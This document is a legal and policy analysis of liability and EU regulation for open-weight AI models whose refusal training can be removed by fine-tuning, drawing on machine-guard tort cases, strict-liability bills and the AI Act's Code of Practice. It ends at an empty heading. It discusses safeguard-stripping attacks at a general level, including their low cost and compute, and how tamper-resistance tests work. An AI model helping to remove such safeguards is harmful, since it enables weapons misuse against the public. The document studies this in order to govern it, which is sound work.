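Under *The T.J. Hooper*, an industry cannot set its own standard of care, but courts still give great weight to custom. *Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) argues that this discourages people from developing safer methods. Courts presume that a defendant who departed from a safety custom was careless unless the defendant proves otherwise. Some states also exclude expert evidence outside the scientific consensus, which makes a new method harder to defend.

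In one hypothetical example, a doctor named Jane invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people hurt in car accidents. Her method permanently injures 20 of every 1,000 patients, while the customary method injures 50 and costs the same. Doctors who use the customary method may defeat all 50 claims by showing that they followed custom, but Jane may have to compensate all 20 of her injured patients. At $1 million per injury, she could owe $20 million for using the safer method, while the other doctors owe nothing. Inventors in Jane's position may therefore give up or make only small changes to accepted methods.

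Parchomovsky and Stein propose that courts either stop giving custom a special status and compare costs and benefits instead, or treat worthwhile innovations as if they were already customary. They admit that custom makes facts easier to establish, protects defendants from jurors' biases and makes verdicts more predictable, but they consider these benefits small compared with the value of a successful invention.

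It is doubtful how far the argument applies to tamper resistance. Courts give custom the most weight in medicine, and open-weight developers have hardly any settled customs about tampering. Jane's method also replaces the old one and injures patients who would otherwise have been treated differently. A new tamper defence is usually added to ordinary refusal training, so if it fails, the model is about as dangerous as it would have been without it. A claimant would therefore struggle to show that adding the defence was careless, unless the developer relied on it, while it was still unproven, as a reason to skip filtering or to publish a model it would otherwise have withheld.

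Negligence law also favours innovators in one respect, because a developer who took reasonable care pays nothing even if the new technology hurts people, and the victims bear the loss. Henderson (2016), in *Torts v. Technology*, points to other American rules that encourage dangerous innovation, such as limited liability for shareholders.

### Laws that force technology forward

A court in a negligence case asks whether the defendant used the technology that existed. A legislature can instead set a deadline for an industry to do something that nobody can do yet. The United States tried this with cars. In the 1960s, federal emission limits had been held to what was already feasible, and the industry had progressed slowly, as the court recounted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired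 to delay pollution controls.

At the end of 1970, Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than the 1970 limits allowed. Manufacturers could get a one-year delay only if they showed that they had tried in good faith to comply and that the necessary technology was not available.

Several companies applied, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused in May 1972. It had data from 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had completed the required 50,000 miles. The agency instead predicted success with the formula

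emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

The agency gave Ford's cars a factor of 0.80 for unburned fuel, which meant that they would become cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. The limit was 0.41 grams a mile, so a car that emitted 0.30 grams a mile at 4,000 miles would pass with the agency's factor, ending at 0.24, and fail with the academy's, ending at 0.75.

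The companies challenged the agency's refusal to delay the new limits in court. Judge Leventhal agreed that the agency could count on progress before production began, but held that it had to show its method of prediction was reliable. He also compared the harm that each possible mistake would cause. A needless delay would add little pollution, because the 1974 limits were already strict. A wrong refusal could cause grave economic damage, and everyone knew the government would not shut down the car industry. If it relaxed the new limits at the last minute to rescue a company that had fallen behind, it would put the company furthest ahead, probably Ford, at a disadvantage, because that company's cleaner cars would drive less well.

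The court sent the case back, and that April the agency issued a new *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), which granted the delay but set interim limits. Manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most American cars from the 1975 model year. Congress and the agency postponed the full targets several more times, so the target for unburned fuel took effect only in 1980 and the one for carbon monoxide in the early 1980s. Despite these delays, the law brought a new technology into general use.

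A regulator who used a 500-step test to predict how a tamper defence would perform after 5,000 steps would face the same objection as the EPA. But comparing mistakes as Leventhal did might favour strict rules for open-weight models. Delaying the car limits by a year added a limited amount of pollution, whereas exempting a dangerous model for a year would put its weights into circulation permanently. Courts have sometimes asked for less proof of feasibility when the danger is clear. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975) describes a ruling that upheld strict limits on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride gas without proof that the industry could meet them.

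In 2002 New Jersey passed a law that would require almost all handguns sold by dealers in the state to be personalized, meaning that only an authorised user can fire them. The requirement would take effect about three years after the state's attorney general found that personalized handguns were on sale anywhere in the country.

The first shop to sell a personalized handgun would thus have started the countdown to New Jersey's statewide mandate. In 2014, dealers in California and Maryland dropped plans to stock a German model, the Armatix iP1, after gun owners protested, and the Maryland dealer received death threats. New Jersey's attorney general later decided that the iP1 did not meet the legal definition of a personalized handgun. The mandate never took effect, and in 2019 the state replaced it with a requirement that dealers stock at least one approved personalized handgun alongside conventional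 ones.

The protests had several causes, but the law gave opponents of the mandate a strong reason to keep the guns out of every shop in the country. Requiring all developers to adopt a tamper defence as soon as one company proved it effective could have a similar result, because companies that disliked the cost would have a reason not to fund or publish the proof. A fixed deadline weakens that incentive, but only if companies cannot get the deadline postponed by neglecting the research. The good-faith condition in the 1970 law was important for this reason.

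## Responsibility when someone else removes the safeguards

If someone retrains a model that refused to help with weapons and uses it in a crime that causes a disaster, the developer can argue that this person is to blame. Courts have often had to decide whether one person's wrongdoing excuses another person who made it possible, but as of 2026 they do not appear to have decided this for a modified open-weight model. The closest precedents concern machines whose owners had removed the safety guards.

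### Intervening acts and foreseeability

Lawyers call the attacker's conduct an intervening act because it comes between the developer's conduct and the harm. If it frees the developer from liability, it is a superseding cause. To decide whether it does, American judges often consult the Restatements, summaries of the common law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is binding only if a court adopts it.

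Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. Section 34 limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this limit in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009) with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. If the driver of an approaching train has plenty of time to stop but hits the car out of malice, the carmaker is not liable. Such malice is too unpredictable to be one of the risks that make it careless to sell a car that stalls.

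Tampering with an open-weight model is different because the risk of tampering is the main reason a release might be careless. Removing safeguards is cheap, researchers have published the methods, and thousands of altered models are already online. The misuse that follows is harder to predict in detail, but a developer that trained its model to refuse questions about weapons plainly expected somebody to ask them. Under the Restatement's test, the attacker's crime would therefore probably not be a superseding cause. The older Restatement (Second) leads to much the same result, because it does not treat a crime as superseding if the crime was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's negligence, as the online law textbook Open Casebook explains. *Operational Agency* is more cautious. It accepts that a user's malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but adds that a developer who carelessly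 built an easily exploited tool may still share liability.

Goldberg and Zipursky think the Restatement (Third) misdescribes the law by treating enabling another person's wrong as ordinary carelessness, when courts allow such claims only on narrower grounds. Someone who lends a car to a driver known to be incompetent can be liable for the crash, but most states that have considered the question do not extend this liability to someone who sells the car or gives it away. The lender is responsible because the lender still controls the car. By that reasoning, a developer that gives away its weights has a better defence than one that keeps control of them, even though giving up control makes the release dangerous.

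Courts have also rejected claims by shooting victims against gun manufacturers. *Port Auths. of NY and NJ v. Arcadian Corp* involved facts even closer to a model-assisted attack. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, killing six people, the building's owner sued fertiliser manufacturers, alleging that the bombers had used their products. The court dismissed the suit because the manufacturers owed no duty and their conduct was not a sufficiently direct cause of the harm.

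A claimant could answer that few buyers turn fertiliser into bombs, while people routinely remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The developer would reply that few of those people go on to hurt anyone. Foreseeability gives the claimant a good argument, but a judge who follows the fertiliser case could dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.

### Altering a safe machine

The leading New York case, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), shows how far a court may go in protecting a manufacturer. Gerald Robinson, aged 17, had worked for about three weeks at a factory that moulded plastic beads onto a cord. Electrical switches stopped the moulding machine from running while its safety gate was open. To keep the cord continuous, the factory cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. Robinson's hand went through the hole and the mould closed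 on it.

The manufacturer knew about the practice. Its representatives had seen holes in the gates of machines it had sold to the factory earlier, and it had refused a request to design a different gate. The jury put 40% of the liability on the manufacturer, but New York's highest court threw out the verdict. Chief Judge Cooke held that a manufacturer must sell a safe product but need not make one that is impossible to abuse. If a third party makes a key safety feature useless, the manufacturer is not responsible, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

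Judge Fuchsberg dissented. The machine cost $28,000, and an expert had described two changes that would have let the factory make its beads safely, one for $200 and the other for $400 to $500. Fuchsberg thought a manufacturer was careless to sell the machine if it knew the gate would be useless and could have solved the problem so cheaply.

*Robinson* is the best precedent for a developer whose model refuses dangerous requests at release. An attacker who trains away the refusals has destroyed a key safety feature, and under Cooke's rule the developer would not be liable merely because it foresaw this. But the rule assumes that the product was safe when it left the manufacturer. A claimant would argue that a model with dangerous knowledge and a safeguard that an attacker can remove for $20 was never safe to publish.

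### Selling a machine built to run without its guard

Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*, the same court declined to extend the rule. Pablo Lopez was driving a forklift in a warehouse when a large roll of paper fell on his head and left him paralysed. The forklift had come with an overhead guard, but his employer had taken it off. According to the dissent in the lower court, the employer had removed the guards from two of its eight forklifts so that they could drive into trucks, and had forbidden using those two to move goods inside the warehouse.

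In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1985), a majority of the New York Appellate Division sent the claim against the forklift's manufacturer to a jury. The guard came off easily and the forklift was more versatile without it, so a jury could find that the manufacturer had intended the forklift to be used both with and without the guard. The New York Court of Appeals affirmed the decision in 1986, citing evidence that the manufacturer had purposely built the forklift to work without its guard. The ruling did not make the manufacturer liable, since the jury still had to decide whether the design was reasonably safe.

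*Lopez* applies most directly to the separate filter programs that some developers publish with their weights. The model runs without them, and a user can leave them out as easily as the employer unbolted the guard. Trained refusals are harder to classify. They are part of the weights, so removing them looks more like cutting a hole in the gate. But developers publish weights so that people can retrain them, and often advertise this. A claimant could argue that a model promoted as adaptable is built to run without its original refusals. The developer would answer that it invited people to add skills, such as Welsh or medical note-taking, and that its licence forbade harmful uses.

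### Warning about a missing guard

In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals considered a different duty, the duty to warn. Luis Liriano, also 17, had worked at a supermarket for a week when he lost his hand and lower forearm in its meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder in or before 1961 with a guard held on by three rivets, and the supermarket had broken the guard off a few weeks before the accident. Hobart began putting warnings against removing the guard on new grinders in 1962, so this one had no warning.

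*Robinson* barred any claim about the grinder's design, but the court held that Hobart could still be liable for failing to warn, because warning users is less demanding than creating a design nobody can defeat. A federal appeals court then upheld Liriano's claim, reasoning that even if everybody can see that a meat grinder is dangerous, a worker may not know that a guard exists. The jury had put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the supermarket, and a second jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano.

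Bowbeer and Killoran, a corporate lawyer and a litigator, criticized the *Liriano* decision in "Liriano v. Hobart Corp" (1999) for encouraging warnings about obvious dangers. They pointed out that Liriano could not read English, so a label probably would not have prevented his injury. Later courts have kept the duty to warn narrow. In *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc* (1999), the New York Appellate Division stressed that Hobart had known that users were routinely removing the guards.

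Developers of open-weight models know this too, so they would meet that condition. A useful warning would tell companies that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals and that they should retest the model afterwards. Like a warning issued after release, it would do little against deliberate tampering.

### A guard that breaks in normal use

*Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (Abdus-Salaam, 2014) added a limit to *Robinson* that could matter a good deal for models. A farmer owned a tractor-driven post hole digger. Its plastic safety shield hit the ground when he dug deep holes, and after several years it was too damaged to stay on, so he threw it away. A family friend later borrowed the digger, and its rotating shaft caught the jacket of his 16-year-old stepdaughter and severed her arm. One engineer admitted that the shield sometimes touched the ground in field trials, but nobody had tested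 how many contacts it could take.

The jury awarded about $8.8 million and put 30% of the responsibility on the farmer and most of the rest on the companies that made and distributed the machine. The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict. The farmer had removed a shield that no longer worked, and a manufacturer cannot rely on *Robinson* if the shield failed because it was badly designed. Judge Smith dissented, noting that the farmer had ignored large warnings and could have bought a new shield for $40.

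Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose is comparable to the hole digging in this case. If a hospital trains a model on its own records and the model stops refusing harmful requests as a result, the hospital has still used the model as the developer intended. A developer that never tested for this would be in much the same position as the company that never tested its shield against the ground. The case gives much less support for holding developers liable for deliberate tampering, since Abdus-Salaam confirmed that manufacturers are not responsible when someone sets out to defeat a sound safety feature.

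### Where machines and models differ

A moulding machine has to close its mould with great force, so the designer can only put a barrier in front of the danger. A general-purpose model does not need detailed knowledge of biological weapons to write letters or code. Its developer can leave out much of that knowledge by filtering the training data, and so rely less on safeguards that others can remove. Having this option weakens the developer's claim that the model was safe until someone altered it.

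The scale of the harm also differs. The hole in Robinson's gate endangered the people who worked at one machine, and his employer could be held to account for it. One person can alter a model and share it with thousands of others, and a victim may never identify any of them. But the comparison favours the developer on intent. The factory was trying to make beads, whereas an attacker wants to do harm, and courts are more reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for someone else's deliberate crime.

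Medicine tampering is a closer analogy. After murders with cyanide-laced Tylenol capsules in 1982, the US Food and Drug Administration required tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter medicines. A woman died in 1986 after taking another poisoned Tylenol capsule. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a lawsuit over her death, a federal district court in New York ruled for the manufacturer, whose packaging made tampering difficult though not impossible. An AI developer could cite the case to argue that tamper-resistant safeguards need not be tamper-proof. But the eventual victims of a modified model don't get the kind of warning that a broken seal can give a customer.

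### Weights as a product

Claimants can also sue under product liability, which depends less on the developer's conduct. They must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm. In the United States, they must first persuade the court that model weights are a product, a category that traditionally means physical goods.

Judges have been wary of treating information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It left open whether software might be one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Model weights run as part of a program, like the app, but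 the harm from a weapons recipe comes from the information in it, as with the book. A claim about how easily the safeguards can be removed concerns design, so it has a better chance than one about the text of an answer.

The claimant must then prove a defect. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability calls a design defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its absence makes the product not reasonably safe. The test resembles negligence, but it applies to the product rather than the developer's efforts. Filtering is the obvious candidate for an alternative design. O'Brien and colleagues built filtered and unfiltered models that were otherwise alike, which is close to the side-by-side comparison a claimant needs. TAR would be a poor candidate because it reduced the model's ability so much. Offering the model only through an API is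 arguably a different product rather than a different design, so a claimant who objects to open release as such would do better to sue in negligence.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers are generally not responsible for misuse or later modification that they could not reasonably foresee. That leaves room for claims about foreseeable modifications, but *Robinson* bars those claims. A developer could therefore win in New York and lose on the same facts in a state that follows the Restatement.

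### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, defines products to include software, however it is supplied, and its preamble names AI systems. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A developer can be liable even if it was not careless, if its product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

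Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or loss of data. It excludes property that the victim uses exclusively for work and data that the victim uses for work at all. People hurt by a modified model could sue, but a company could not sue if a hacker used one to wreck its factory.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would probably qualify, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services probably would not, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. Some open-weight models may not count as open-source software, since many licences restrict use and few developers publish their training code. If a business builds an exempt model into a product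 it sells, a person harmed by the product can sue the business but not the model's original developer.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open weights, lists the liability of those who deploy modified models as the legal answer to fine-tuning attacks. Such liability would work against a company that sells an "uncensored" chatbot, but it is no use against a criminal who keeps the altered model private and little use against a hobbyist who posts it anonymously for free.

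What counts as substantial depends first on product-safety rules. Where those set no threshold, the modification must meet both of these conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk, but a competent developer will have foreseen that change. On a literal reading, the change is then not substantial, so the modifier does not become a manufacturer. A developer that studied tampering carefully would therefore bear liability alone, while one that never considered it could share liability with the modifier. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, perhaps by treating the failure to assess tampering as evidence that the model was defective.

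The original developer can still argue that its model was not defective when it was released. If the claimant proves that it was, however, the Directive does not let the developer pay the victim less because a third party contributed to the harm. The main dispute would therefore be over how much tamper resistance people are entitled to expect. The test covers reasonably foreseeable uses, including some misuse, but the preamble's example of such misuse is a machine operator not paying attention, which is very different from a deliberate attack.

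### The defence based on scientific knowledge

A manufacturer is not liable under the Directive if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The EU's earlier directive, from 1985, contained a similar defence, which the Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95) in 1997.

The test in the British statute was whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this excused companies for knowing no more than their competitors. The court held that the test is objective. Producers are presumed to have the most advanced knowledge in existence, whether or not their industry uses it, as long as that knowledge was accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery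 only in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European producer could hardly be expected to find. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the statute more leniently than the directive allowed.

An AI developer would have great trouble relying on this defence for weak safeguards, because the research on removing them is public, in English and free to read. The developer also could not argue that nobody knew how to build a stronger safeguard, because the defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court refused the defence to suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C because they knew that some blood carried the infection, even though for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags.

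The defence is more likely to succeed when the dangerous ability itself was undiscoverable. For example, a developer might succeed if its model turned out to be useful for designing a toxin and no test available at release could have revealed this. The defence would not be available in a country that has excluded it, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

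The EU's AI Act, which regulates developers before harm occurs, uses a different test for modifiers. It places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The modifier's duties then generally cover only the modification. If the computing used to train the original model is unknown and cannot be estimated, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model in the Act's highest risk class.

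The 5,000-step attack on a model with eight billion parameters, costed earlier at about $20, shows how far tampering falls below this threshold. Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens:

- original training: 8 billion × 15 trillion × 6 = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- threshold: one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- attack: 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

The attacker could use 30,000 times as much computing before becoming a provider. At the same chip speed and price, that would cost about $600,000.

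The threshold is a reasonable way to identify companies that have built something substantially new, and it spares the many small firms that adapt models for ordinary work, but it is a poor measure of danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, written before the guidelines, reported that EU officials expected very few modifiers to fall within the rules. It recommends giving the original developers some duties to reduce the risk from modifications, and adding targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Since removing safeguards takes so little computing power, such duties would have to depend on what the modification does to the model.

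### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published two model bills for American states. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development and release of the most advanced models abnormally dangerous, the category courts use for activities such as blasting.

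The bill covers only catastrophes, which include 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries within a year, more than $1 billion of property damage, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that publishes weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model, or by a model derived from it, within five years of release. Ordinary users, hosting companies and businesses that build on the model would not be liable under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them.

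Strict liability is attractive here because no court would have to decide how much tamper resistance was reasonable. In the earlier invented example for the Hand formula, filtering cut the probability of disaster from 0.4% to 0.1%. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, that saves $30 million in expected liability, so the developer has a reason to filter if filtering costs less than that. The developer also has a reason to look for safeguards that a claimant would never think to mention.

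Strict liability for open release would require legislation because the common-law rule on abnormally dangerous activities fits it poorly. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it remains highly risky when everyone involved takes reasonable care, as blasting does. Open release is dangerous mainly because some users, especially terrorists, will not take reasonable care.

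The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* takes a more conventional approach. It would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and would require proof of a defect. It would also reverse *Robinson* for AI. A developer could blame a third party's "substantial alteration" only if it proved that the alteration caused the harm and was not reasonably foreseeable. A change would not count as a substantial alteration if the developer knew or should have known that the release would enable it. The words "should have known" avoid the European problem of rewarding a developer for an incomplete risk assessment.

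In deciding whether a model was defective, courts would consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning and whether the developer had tested for this before publishing the weights. The developer would have to keep its test records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. These provisions come close to a standard of care for tamper resistance, though they set no numerical threshold for "reasonably robust".

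### Objections to strict liability

The developer bears all the liability but receives only part of the benefit. In the example above, the filtered model still carries 0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million of expected liability. If an open release would gain the public $30 million but the developer only $5 million, the release would be worthwhile, but the developer would not make it. This is a version of Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence, and it applies especially to developers who give their models away. Supporters of strict liability could reply that a government can subsidise valuable releases, but nobody can reverse a catastrophic one.

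Another objection is that the bills wrongly single out open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from the open-weight Llama 2 and also from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. The catastrophe bill largely avoids this criticism because it applies to closed models too. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the operator of a closed model can also inspect its customers' training data and withdraw the altered model.

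The details of the bills also raise problems. The catastrophe bill would apply only to developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ operations in a training run, a figure that the institute leaves for legislators to confirm, so it would not cover a dangerous model from a developer that used less computation. Its five-year limit gives developers some certainty, but the weights will still be in circulation after it expires. The product bill would apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the developer released the model earlier. A company can improve a closed model before that date, but it cannot change weights that people have already downloaded.

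*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, proposes protecting developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models if they submit to an approved private regulator. The protection would be either complete immunity or a presumption in the developer's favour that a claimant could rebut. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model. For an open-weight developer, complete immunity would remove almost every claim discussed here, and victims could sue only the attacker. Whether that is acceptable would depend on how much tamper resistance the private regulator required of developers.

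## "State of the art" as a legal standard, and the EU's rules for advanced models

A regulator that requires tamper resistance must specify how much, but any figure it writes into law may be out of date within a year. Legislators often avoid this problem by referring to current technology, usually with the phrase "state of the art". But the phrase can mean either what a good company does or what the best laboratory can do, and even the best laboratory's protection may be too weak for the danger. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered both difficulties in a 1970s case about a nuclear reactor.

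### Three levels of protection

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Reactors of this type turn uranium into plutonium fuel as they run. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site asked the courts to revoke the permit. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only if it took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for fast breeders.

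In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the Atomic Energy Act's reference to both scientific knowledge and technology was precise enough, and compared it with two weaker standards. The first refers to generally recognised technical rules. An agency then only has to find out what most practitioners accept, but accepted practice lags behind new technology. The second refers to the state of the art, which includes methods that the trade has not yet generally recognised or confirmed in practice. This keeps the law up to date, but makes it harder for agencies and courts to establish the facts.

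Accepted practice and the state of the art are standards that require only what engineers can build, while the state of science and technology can require more. The court held that an operator must take the precautions that current science considers necessary, and that if these are not yet technically feasible, the authority must refuse the licence.

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that this standard allows an authority to license a reactor even if nobody can completely rule out future damage. But the probability of an accident has to be as low as possible, and the graver the possible harm, the lower it has to be. The judges left it to the executive to decide how much of this residual risk to accept. They also thought rigid rules would hold back technical development and safety, which is an argument against writing a figure such as 5,000 training steps into a statute.

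The table applies the three standards to an open-weight model that has dangerous biological knowledge.

| Standard | What an agency has to establish | What it would probably demand in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted practice | What most developers do | Training the model to refuse, perhaps with separate filter programs |
| State of the art | What the most advanced usable methods achieve | Filtered training data, outside tests and perhaps an added tamper defence |
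| State of science and technology | What protection the danger makes necessary | Protection that holds against likely attackers, or no open release |

The developer in the example release, whose added defence failed after several hundred steps of outside testing, would probably meet the weakest standard. It would have trouble meeting the state-of-the-art standard because it did not filter its data, though it could argue that its defence should be compared with other defences for finished models. It would fail the strictest standard because it knows that the safeguards will not hold.

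There is a good case for judging such a release as strictly as a reactor, because the harm could be enormous and published weights can't be recalled, whereas an authority can shut down a reactor. But a reactor is one machine on one site, so engineers can try to calculate the chance of an accident. The risk from a model depends on how many people might misuse it and how skilled they are. Since both are unknown, it is hard to say what protection is necessary. Germany also reserved this standard for nuclear power and a few other serious dangers, so its example supports strict treatment of the most dangerous models but not of open weights in general.

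### Which models Article 55 covers

The EU's AI Act places its main safety duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale harm that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. These duties are in Article 55. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises them as follows:

- evaluate the model for systemic risks;
- judge how serious those risks are and mitigate them;
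- keep records of serious incidents and report them;
- keep the model secure against digital and physical intrusion.

Article 55 mentions the state of the art only when it requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect it. The duty to mitigate has no such qualification, so a developer can't rely on the Act's wording to argue that using the best available defence is enough.

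The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. At 6 operations per parameter for each token, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that threshold at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 15 trillion) = about 111 billion parameters.

Many large open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this estimate. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. Until the Commission does, Article 55 does not require the developer to protect the model's safeguards.

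Publishing the weights does not release a developer from Article 55. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, mainly those to supply technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the documentation exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The exemption therefore matters little for tamper resistance, because Article 55 applies in full to every model above the threshold, and only to those models, whatever their licence.

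The definition of systemic risk creates a more serious gap, because it covers only risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to comply, and urged the Commission to apply the definition strictly. The developer of an open-weight model three months behind the best closed models could then argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. Yet that model might be more dangerous than a more capable closed one, whose operator can still block abusers. If the Commission limits the rules to frontier models, it should consider how a developer releases a model as well as how capable the model is.

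### The Code of Practice and its definitions

The guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign can demonstrate compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code, while others have to prove compliance by other means. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses those other means.

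The part about systemic risk, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has a glossary with three definitions that are important for tamper resistance:

- "Best practice" covers the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time.
- "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
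- "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

German case law is a useful comparison, but it does not determine what these words mean, since EU law has its own concepts. Best practice is close to generally accepted practice, except that the practitioners are a handful of companies. The Code's state of the art includes research, so it is broader than the German term usually translated the same way. "Appropriate" could be the most demanding of the three terms, even though it sounds the weakest, because it depends on what the purpose requires and not on what technology can do. Other EU laws use similar phrases differently. In data-protection law, the state of the art is one factor among several, and the scientific-knowledge defence in product liability concerns whether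 anyone could have discovered a defect.

Under the chapter's opening recitals, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Ordinary refusal training cannot rule out the risk from a model with dangerous biological knowledge, because a few dozen steps of fine-tuning tend to undo it. The developer would therefore have to look to the forefront of research.

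A developer would not have to adopt every new method it found there. TAR, for example, reduced the model's abilities so much that a developer could reasonably call the method unsuitable. Another recital encourages precise methods, such as those that reduce biological risks without unduly harming useful biomedical abilities, and acknowledges that they take more effort. A developer could cite this recital against a crude data filter that removes much harmless biology, but could hardly cite it against all filtering. The developer must also be able to justify its choice of method if asked by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

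### Tests that match the attacker

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, to bring out what a model can do. At a minimum, testers must match the abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the scenario under study. If that scenario involves a skilled group with its own biological data, fine-tuning the model for 64 steps on generic harmful questions would not be enough. For open weights, testers should also assume that an unskilled criminal can download a version that an expert has already altered.

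The tests must also measure how well the safeguards withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. A developer must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more it relies on that safeguard to call the risk acceptable. It must consider whether anyone has already circumvented the safeguard and how likely the safeguard is to weaken later. The developer in the example release therefore could not report its own result of several thousand steps and leave out the outside testers' result of several hundred.

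Results have to be reproducible, and test teams need enough computing power for long runs and repeats. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. A single fine-tuning run would fall well short, because some published defences failed when testers changed only the random seed.

Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A developer can do without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second exception should rarely cover the first open release of a model previously available only through an API, because publishing the weights creates a new route to misuse even if the model has not changed.

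Appendix 3 does not set an attack budget, in steps or dollars, that safeguards must withstand once the weights are public. The chapter is far more specific about theft. Developers must protect unpublished weights against attackers who include a group with the skills of about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. At $20 a run, a million dollars would pay for 50,000 of the fine-tuning attacks costed earlier. The duty to protect the weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them.

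### Two readings of "sufficiently robust"

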